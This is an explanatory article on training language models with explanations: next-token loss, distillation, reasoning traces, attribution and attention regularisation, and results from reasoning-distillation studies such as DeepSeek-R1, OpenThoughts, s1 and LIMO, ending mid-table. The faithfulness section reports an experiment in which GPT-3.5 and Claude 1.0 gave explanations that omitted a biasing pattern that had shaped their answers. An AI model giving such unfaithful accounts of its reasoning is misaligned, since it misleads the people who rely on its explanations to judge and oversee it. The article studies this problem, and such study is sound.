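# Using model explanations to improve models: training on reasoning traces, attributions and attention

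## What counts as an explanation a model can be trained on

An explanation of a model's answer is an account of how the model arrived at it. It can be text, such as the worked solution to an arithmetic problem, or numbers that rate how much each word of the input influenced the answer. Explanations are usually for people, such as a fact-checker deciding whether to rely on the answer or an engineer looking for a fault. Developers can also train a model to reproduce explanations along with answers, in the hope that it will do better on new questions.

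### Predicting tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, and it answers a question by continuing the question in the same way.

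Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine these probabilities. Error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". A correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. During training, the model's input is always the true preceding text, even where the model would have written something else.

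Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, those texts are example responses to requests, and the loss is still cross-entropy.

Take a small problem. A shop has 12 boxes with 6 pens in each, and it sells 20 pens. How many pens are left? When the developer supplies only the answer, the training target is

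> 52

and, if 52 is a single token, the loss is −ln p(52 | question). A model that gives 52 a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 3. Any change to the parameters that makes 52 likelier after this question will reduce that loss. Learning to multiply and subtract would do it, and so would memorising the question together with its answer.

### Teacher and student

The target can also come from another model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or internal quantities of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and trained small networks on the full set of probabilities that a large network assigns. In the paper's example, a good image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Such ratios carry information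 about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" lacks.

Very small probabilities hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution first. A network ends by computing a raw score z for each option, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together:

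> q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained on the labels alone made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match a large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, and the large network itself made 67. The experimenters then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the experimenters corrected a general bias against that class. It had learned about threes from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

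### Explanations made of text

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A rationale is a short written justification of an answer, by a person or a model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes the difference in order as a difference in what depends on what. A system that predicts first and explains afterwards draws the answer ŷ from the input x, and then the explanation z from both:

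> ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x),  z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

With a reasoning trace r, the answer depends on the text before it:

> r ~ p(r | x),  ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

In both cases the explanation consists of tokens, so the ordinary loss can train on it with no alteration. With a trace, the target for the pens becomes

> 12 × 6 = 72. 72 − 20 = 52. The answer is 52.

and the loss adds up −ln p over all of these tokens. The model now has to predict 72 after "12 × 6 =" and 52 after "72 − 20 =". Each step takes one operation, where the bare answer demanded two at once. The number 72 appears nowhere in the question. Once the trace contains it, it is part of the input to the next step, both in training and later when the model writes traces of its own. On the other side of the ledger, the loss counts the word "The" exactly as it counts 72, and the final answer is a small share of the total.

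### Explanations made of scores

An attribution is a score for each part of the input that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. For a question of n tokens it is a list of n numbers, a_1 to a_n. The simplest way to get one uses the same calculus as training. A model represents every token as a vector, its embedding, and one can compute how quickly the probability of the answer would change if that vector moved a little. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, a survey of ways to put explanations to use, give the length of this gradient as the basic score:

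> a_i = ‖ ∂p(ŷ | x) / ∂x_i ‖

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so that a word can count for or against the answer. For a single label, this takes one forward run and one backward run, whereas masking the words one at a time takes a run for every word. For a written response, the gradient method needs a backward run for each word of the response. A known weakness of these scores is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the model is almost certain of 52, slightly changing any one word's embedding barely changes the probability, so every score is close to zero, including the score for "20".

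Attention weights are numbers that the model computes anyway. They belong to the transformer, the design that underlies current language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. At every position, a component called an attention head derives three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. Softmax turns these matches into weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights. Stacking the vectors of all positions into matrices Q, K and V gives

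> Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d_k is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which would push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. In a model that writes from left to right, the program sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

When the model is about to write 52, each head therefore has a distribution over the question and whatever the model has written since. The part of the original transformer that writes text had six layers with eight heads in each, so there were 48 distributions over the preceding text at every position. Anyone who wants to train on attention as a record of which words the answer rests on has to choose among these distributions or average them.

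Neither gradients nor attention weights appear in the text that the model writes, so the next-token loss sets no target for them. A developer who wants to shape them adds a term:

> L = L_answer + λ · D(t, a)

Here t is the desired pattern, a is the model's actual pattern, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much this matters relative to the answer. When a is an attribution, the technique goes by the name of explanation regularisation. The pattern t often comes from human highlights, the words that people have marked as the reason for a label. For the pens, the target could be

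> 12: 0.25, 6: 0.25, 20: 0.25, sells: 0.25, every other word: 0

If the model's scores also sum to one, D can be the KL divergence, Σ t_i ln(t_i / a_i). It is zero for a perfect match and ln 5, about 1.6, for a head that puts a weight of 0.05 on each of the four words. The KL divergence has no upper limit and changes when t and a are swapped. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, is bounded and symmetric. Training on gradient scores takes more computation, because a is already a derivative and has to be differentiated again.

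This target contains much less information than the trace. It leaves out the 72, and the same three numbers would also fit 12 + 6 + 20 = 38. It can still steer a model away from irrelevant words. If the question mentioned that the shop opened 8 years ago, the target would assign zero to the 8.

### Faithful, plausible and useful for training

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations will read well but may not reflect how the model made those decisions.

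Reasoning traces can have the same fault. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote explanations that did not mention that this pattern had influenced their answers.

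Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly, so the usual tests of highlighted words are indirect. Deleting the words should make the model less confident of its answer (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve the answer (sufficiency). But deletion also produces an unnatural sentence, which may itself change the model's output. Sun still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can't replace such measures, because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility. Similarly, a loss that pulls attributions towards human highlights pulls them towards what people find plausible, without ensuring that they stay faithful.

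Usefulness is distinct from both properties. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could take sensible-looking highlights as a sign that the model was right, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

An explanation can help train a student model even if it misdescribes how the teacher reached its answer, because the loss compares the student's output with the target regardless of how the target was produced. Suppose a teacher has memorised that the answer to the pens problem is 52 and adds "12 × 6 = 72. 72 − 20 = 52" afterwards. The trace is false as an account of the teacher, but the arithmetic is sound, and a student that learns it can apply it to 15 boxes of 8. The soft targets of Hinton and colleagues give no reasons at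 all, yet they halved the student's errors. Conversely, a faithful account of a bad shortcut would teach the student the shortcut. An explanation's value for training therefore has to be tested separately, by how well the student performs afterwards.

### From human explanations to model explanations

Researchers began using the two kinds of target at about the same time. In 2017 they added a loss term on a network's gradients, and the first large collections of written explanations followed. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) extended a set of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators first highlighted the words they considered essential and then used them to write an explanation, so the dataset offers both kinds of target for the same examples.

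Camburu and colleagues had reason to expect explanations to help, because telltale words are less useful for writing a correct explanation than for guessing a label. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair used such words to get 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar network produced correct explanations for only about 7 of the 100. The researchers then trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on a weighted sum of the label loss and the explanation loss. Its accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% without explanations, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version that wrote the explanation first and inferred the label from that text alone gave better explanations, but its accuracy fell to about 82%.

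*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) did report a gain. Its dataset, CoS-E, contains human highlights and written explanations for a multiple-choice test of common sense. BERT, an early transformer, scored 63.8% on the 950 development questions. Adding the human explanations to its input during training but not testing raised the score to 65.5%, a difference of about 16 questions that could be chance. The score rose to 72.6% when a second language model, fine-tuned on the human explanations, wrote a new one for each question and BERT received these in both training and testing. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the text available while answering, and some of it may reflect knowledge from the second model.

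By 2023 the two lines of work had separated by model size. Zhao and colleagues divided their survey between models of up to about a billion parameters, which developers fine-tune for one task, and larger ones, which users steer with prompts. For the smaller models, "improving models" mainly meant explanation regularisation, which trains a model to rely on the same words that people mark. The studies they surveyed found little effect on test data that resembled the training data, but larger gains on data from other sources. Zhao and colleagues judged the more computationally demanding attribution methods infeasible for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That judgement is now somewhat dated, since Sun cites work up to 2026 that adapts attribution to models that generate long outputs. For the large models, Zhao and colleagues turned to explanations in text, which could go into the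 prompt or into a smaller model's training data. The second approach, called explanation tuning, trains a student model on detailed step-by-step answers from GPT-4. It was meant to help because earlier students that imitated a large model's replies had mostly picked up its style and little of its reasoning.

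## Training a small model on a larger model's reasoning

Explanation tuning is an early form of reasoning distillation, in which a large model writes out solutions to many problems and a developer fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The small model is much cheaper to run, and the solutions can be cheap to produce. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) that creating the fine-tuning data for its reasoning model R1 cost about $10,000, or 5,000 GPU-hours. It then reused the final version of that data to train six smaller models.

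### From questions to a trained student

The developer starts with questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks that come with tests. The teacher attempts each question, often several times, and because it picks its tokens at random from its distribution, the attempts differ. A program then discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, a step called rejection sampling. Each surviving example consists of a question x, a trace r and an answer y. The developer fine-tunes the student on these examples with the ordinary next-token loss:

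> L = − Σ_t ln p_S(r_t | x, r_<t) − Σ_t ln p_S(y_t | x, r, y_<t)

Here p_S is the student's probability, and r_<t is the part of the trace before token t. The first sum covers the trace and the second covers the answer. The question is only input, so its tokens usually don't count towards the loss. After training, the student writes its own trace for each new question before answering.

The check covers only the answer. For the pens problem, "12 × 6 = 62. 62 − 20 = 52" would pass because its two errors cancel out.

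The students of Hinton and colleagues saw the teacher's full set of probabilities. A student of this newer kind sees only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick, so the developer needs nothing from the teacher except text. With enough samples the two approaches converge. Write s for the whole text, trace and answer together, and p_T for the teacher's probability of writing it. The average loss over the teacher's samples is

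> E[−ln p_S(s | x)] = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The first term, the entropy of the teacher, measures how varied its texts are. Training the student can't change this term, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence between teacher and student. Rejection sampling changes the target to the teacher's distribution over texts that end in the right answer. A single trace gives very little information about that distribution, which is one reason to sample several per question.

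Another variant treats the rationale as a separate task. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step*, put one of two markers in front of each question. After the first marker the student had to give the label, and after the second it had to write the rationale. The loss is a weighted sum:

> L = − ln p_S(y | x, label) − λ ln p_S(r | x, rationale)

At test time the user supplies only the label marker, and the student answers immediately. This requires no extra tokens, but the rationale can affect the answer only through the parameters the two tasks share. A student that must answer 52 immediately never has the 72 in its input. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues used a similar summed loss with human explanations and found no gain in accuracy.

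### Results from 2022 and 2023

Two papers from December 2022 tested student models that write out their reasoning. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 on reasoning traces from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The student's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, rose from 8.1% to 22.0%. PaLM solved about 57%.

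In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to teach students with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the largest student scored about 33% when trained on one trace per question and about 53% when trained on 64. The questions were the same, so the student gained from seeing different routes to the same answers.

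The best-known result of Hsieh and colleagues is that a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available examples, outperformed PaLM on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison favors T5, which had trained on thousands of examples of the task, while PaLM had only a few in its prompt. The fairer baseline is the same T5 model trained on labels alone, and the gains over it were smaller. For a T5 model with 220 million parameters, adding rationales raised accuracy from about 88.4% to 89.5% on the e-SNLI data of Camburu and colleagues, and from about 62.6% to 65.5% on a set of arithmetic problems.

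These students each learned a single task. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft tried to train a general assistant in the same way. They collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, using prompts that asked for step-by-step explanations, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, Orca, on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT, 67.4% for GPT-4 and 23.3% for Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Orca had far more training data than Vicuna as well as more detailed answers, so we can't attribute the gap to the explanations alone.

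### Does imitation copy only style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), criticised models like Vicuna. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests, the students hardly improved on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well, and some got worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual knowledge. More imitation data did little to close the gap, whereas starting from a larger base model helped. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to improve the base models.

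Even in that study, imitation worked when the data focused on one kind of task. Reasoning distillation focuses on mathematics, code and science, and later tests scored the final answer, so a model couldn't do well just by writing fluently.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

R1 learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, in which it practised on problems and received a reward for right answers. The roughly 800,000 examples used to train its students came from an intermediate stage of that training. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. The developers sampled several attempts at each and kept only correct ones, using a second DeepSeek model as judge where no simple rule could check the answer. They also removed traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation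 and similar tasks. By the company's count, the 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens in all.

The students were open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek fine-tuned each for two or three passes through the data, with no reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American contest for secondary-school students, MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

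| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
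| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then a leading general model. But it was well behind GPT-4o in programming and in science, where random guessing would score 25% on the GPQA test. AIME scores improve little beyond about 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student still scored far above the 47.0% that the same base model reached on AIME after reinforcement learning alone.

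AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. DeepSeek averaged its results over 64 attempts at each one, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make the problems more representative. The company also concedes that its filter for test questions in the training data would miss paraphrases, so later contests are a better guide. When other researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter student, it solved 51.3% of the 2024 problems and 38.0% of the 2025 problems, though the 2025 set may have been harder.

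These scores also don't show how much the traces contributed. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models had already received extra training in mathematics, and GPT-4o differs from all the students in many ways. A proper test would have to train the same student on different data.

### Which questions, and how many traces

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments of that kind. For nearly every one, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They changed one stage of the pipeline at a time and kept the best option before moving to the next.

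The source of the questions made a large difference. The researchers tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, with R1 writing all the answers. The best and worst programming sources were 17.2 points apart on the overall average. Questions written by people were not consistently better than those generated by a language model. Mixing many sources for variety lowered scores. The two best programming sources together gave an average of 41.3, while the sixteen best gave 36.4. Selecting hard questions also helped. For programming, the researchers asked a language model to rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model.

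Checking the answers, the third step of the standard procedure, made little difference. For mathematics, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and compared several ways of choosing half of them. The student averaged 41.6 when trained on a random half, 40.0 on answers that a GPT model had verified, and 41.9 on all 63,200. In code and science, some filters did slightly better than random selection, but none clearly beat keeping everything. One possible reason is that filtering for correct answers tends to remove the hardest questions, which were the most useful. R1 gets most of the questions right, so the finding doesn't show that a larger share of errors would be harmless.

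Training on several traces per question worked about as well as training on more questions. In science, the average score was 35.0 with one trace per question and 36.2 with sixteen, although the dataset with sixteen had far fewer different questions. Ho, Schmid and Yun had found the same on a smaller scale. Sampling more traces therefore gives developers an inexpensive way to enlarge a dataset when good questions run out.

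Scores rose steadily as the datasets grew from 316 examples to 31,600, so the researchers scaled the recipe up to 1.2 million examples, with sixteen answers to each of roughly 75,000 questions. They also changed the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Qwen. QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on several tests, but models trained on its answers did better.

The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on twelve tests. DeepSeek's student of the same size averaged 42.9, and the Qwen model before any training on traces averaged 24.0. On AIME 2025, the three models scored 53.3, 38.0 and 8.0, respectively. On GPQA Diamond, Guha and colleagues reported a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's student, which they measured at 33.2%. DeepSeek had reported 49.1% for the same student, which would cut the lead to less than five points. Differences in test procedure can evidently be as large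 as the differences between models that researchers hope to measure.

Training did not improve OpenThinker3-7B on every benchmark. It scored 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, down from 12.7% for the Qwen model before this training. Traces about competition problems do little to teach a small model specialised knowledge it lacks.

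### A thousand traces

Two other papers from early 2025 instead used small, carefully selected datasets. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning was visible at the time, wrote the traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the AIME 2024 score of the student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the program also made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one more AIME problem than the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%.

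*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a student of the same size on 817 selected examples and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. The paper proposes that a modern base model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics but does not tend to work through problems at length, and that a few good examples could be enough to make it do so.

Small datasets seem to be enough mainly for larger students. Bespoke-Stratos-7B, a predecessor of the OpenThoughts models, was trained on 17,000 traces and scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than the 15.0% of the Qwen model it started from. A second model trained on 114,000 traces scored 29.3%, and a third trained on about a million scored 60.7%. The recipe also improved between these versions, so the larger datasets don't explain all of the gain. Guha and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter student on the LIMO data and on an updated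 version of the s1 data, and their own dataset gave better results at comparable sizes. Even at 32 billion parameters, the small datasets don't give the best results. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6%, although its teacher was also different.

Both sets of results bear on the objection of Gudibande and colleagues that the student copies style. Training on 1,000 examples can nearly double a model's mathematics score, but so few examples can't have taught it much mathematics. They have changed its style of working, so that it now writes more steps, checks them and tries another approach when one fails. The student does copy style, then, but in a reasoning trace the style is part of the ability. Gudibande and colleagues also expected gains where the training data was dense and little improvement elsewhere, and thought that the base model would set the limit.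 This part of the objection has held up reasonably well too. The fall on Humanity's Last Exam fits it, as does the much greater benefit that 32-billion-parameter students get from a small dataset.

Better base models and teachers have since raised the scores further. In May 2025 DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 family on traces from an updated R1. The company reported that the model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 and 76.3% on AIME 2025, higher than its 70-billion-parameter student model from four months earlier.

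### Where traces help and what they cost

Unlike these experiments, *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compares training on long reasoning traces with training on short answers to the same questions. The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. It answered every question in both modes, which gave 1.6 million pairs of answers, about 1.3 million on general questions and 300,000 on mathematics. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One copy of each learned from the short answers, which is ordinary instruction tuning, and another learned from the traces.

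Some of the short answers included working. For one problem about a limit, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters of working with reasoning off and 11,225 with reasoning on. In mathematics, the study therefore mostly compares a brief worked solution with a long exploratory one. It measures what the extra length adds, and the benefit of including any working at all would be additional.

The researchers tested the student models on twelve benchmarks in four groups, based on whether the questions were mathematical or general and multiple-choice or open-ended. They used another large model to check whether each answer was right.

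After training on the general questions, the students that had learned from traces did better than those that had learned from short answers on both kinds of mathematics question and on general open questions, which included reading comprehension and following formal instructions. Their advantage on these questions grew with the student's size, and a student with 3 billion parameters matched or came close to one with 14 billion that had learned from short answers. On general multiple-choice questions, such as those about common sense and everyday science, the gains were small and inconsistent, and below 1.5 billion parameters the short answers were at least as good.

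Training on mathematics alone gave similar results, but students had to be larger before traces beat short answers. Traces were better from about 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, from 7 billion on general multiple choice, and only at 14 billion on general open questions. For students with at least 3 billion parameters, the 300,000 mathematical traces worked about as well for mathematics as the 1.3 million general ones.

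Boizard and colleagues also tried to combine the two kinds of answer:

- **Mixed from the start.** With 25% to 50% traces, students did better in mathematics than with short answers alone and still wrote concisely. Results varied a good deal from one mixture to the next, and above 50% the students switched abruptly to writing long traces for everything.
- **Short answers first, then traces.** The preliminary stage did not raise accuracy, except that the smallest student did best on general multiple choice with short answers only. On multiple-choice questions the benefit of more traces levelled off, at a share of 25% for general questions and 75% for mathematics. On open questions it kept growing.
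- **General traces first, then mathematical ones.** This gave the best mathematics scores for students of 1.5 billion parameters or more. The 0.5-billion student got worse across the board, a sign that it was losing what it had learned earlier.

A student that reasons generates more tokens, so on open questions it takes about 7 times as much compute to run as the same student with short answers. On general multiple choice, where reasoning helps least, the factor is 10 to 15. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter student that uses 7 times as much compute takes about as much as a 21-billion-parameter model with short answers. That is more than the 14-billion-parameter model it matches, which makes the student's result less impressive than its size suggests.

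When Boizard and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation, students trained on short answers were always among the most efficient choices, for both training and use. Making such a student larger was a reliable way to use a given amount of computation until its accuracy began to level off. Students trained to reason became competitive at larger sizes, particularly above 7 billion parameters, where they reached accuracies that the others did not. Training on reasoning traces alone was never the most efficient use of training computation, but training on a mixture of traces and short answers often was. A developer whose main constraint is memory, such as one building a model for a phone, might still prefer a small model that writes out its reasoning.

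Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, but stopping the model at a fixed length reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile. Some mathematics scores improved when the student models could generate up to 32,768 tokens, twice the length they had seen in training.

The study used one teacher and one family of students, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and its mathematics questions came from collections similar to those behind the models' earlier successes. Within those limits, it is the clearest evidence that long traces themselves improve a student, beyond the effect of good questions or a strong teacher.

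### Access to traces

Training a small model this way requires a larger model whose reasoning the developer can read. Guha and colleagues say this work became possible with the release of Gemini, QwQ and R1, whose reasoning traces users could read. DeepSeek published R1's parameters under the MIT licence, which allows others to train models on R1's output.

The leading American companies now mostly show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw traces. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Google replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries in May 2025. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4. All three companies' terms also restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. A summary can still serve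 as training text, but it lacks the false starts and corrections that make up much of a raw trace.

In July 2026, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its model Kimi K3 by distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

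In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and the breach of terms, and they consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They say the abilities that DeepSeek and MiniMax sought to copy included reasoning, and those that Moonshot sought to copy included software engineering and mathematics.

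Some of the American models that NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used to train R1 came out after R1 did. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train both R1 and V3, the general model on which R1 is based. R1 appeared in January 2025, but the agencies' list includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in February, August and September of that year. These three may have contributed to later versions, but not to the original R1 or the traces that trained its six students. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available early enough.

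China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

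## Fitting the reasoning to the student

A less accurate model can be a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from the stronger R1. Training very small students on a strong teacher's traces can even leave them scoring lower than before training.

### Why good traces can harm a student

One proposed explanation starts from the loss. Let z_i be the student's raw score for token i and p_i the probability that softmax derives from it. The gradient of the loss at one position is

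> ∂L / ∂z_i = p_i − 1 for the token in the trace, and p_i for every other token

If the student already gave a token in the trace a probability of 0.9, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 0.1. If the student gave it a probability of 0.005, the strength is 0.995, about ten times as much. A few very improbable tokens can therefore dominate an update.

*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) counted the tokens in R1's solutions to the 1,000 problems of s1 that a student model finds improbable. Qwen3-0.6B, a student with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned a probability below 1% to 6.7% of the tokens. Each of these adds at least ln 100, or 4.6, to the loss, while the average token adds roughly 0.86, so together they account for at least a third of the loss. Many of them are connecting words at points where the reasoning could branch, and Kim and colleagues suggest that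 a small model cannot represent all the branches that a large one can.

Large gradients can't be the whole explanation. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that long and short solutions produce in Qwen students of three sizes. Long solutions gave larger gradients throughout, but the difference was slight in the smallest student. For the parameters that compute attention values, the overall size of the gradient rose from 1.60 with short solutions to 1.68 with long ones in a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 2.08 to 3.36 in one with 7 billion. Yet it was the larger student that did slightly better with long traces. Lan and colleagues take its large gradients as a sign that it can make use of long traces.

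The other explanation is that longer solutions give the student more chances to go wrong. After training, the student has to continue from its own text instead of the teacher's. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never repairs. It will finish 82% of 20-step solutions correctly, but only 13% of 200-step solutions. The checks and corrections in long traces help only if the student can carry them out. Small students also get stuck in loops. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on R1's long traces.

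### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested ten instruction-tuned students from the Qwen and Llama families. The questions came from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. In the other, the teachers were ordinary instruction-tuned models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, in percent.

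| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
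| Llama, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
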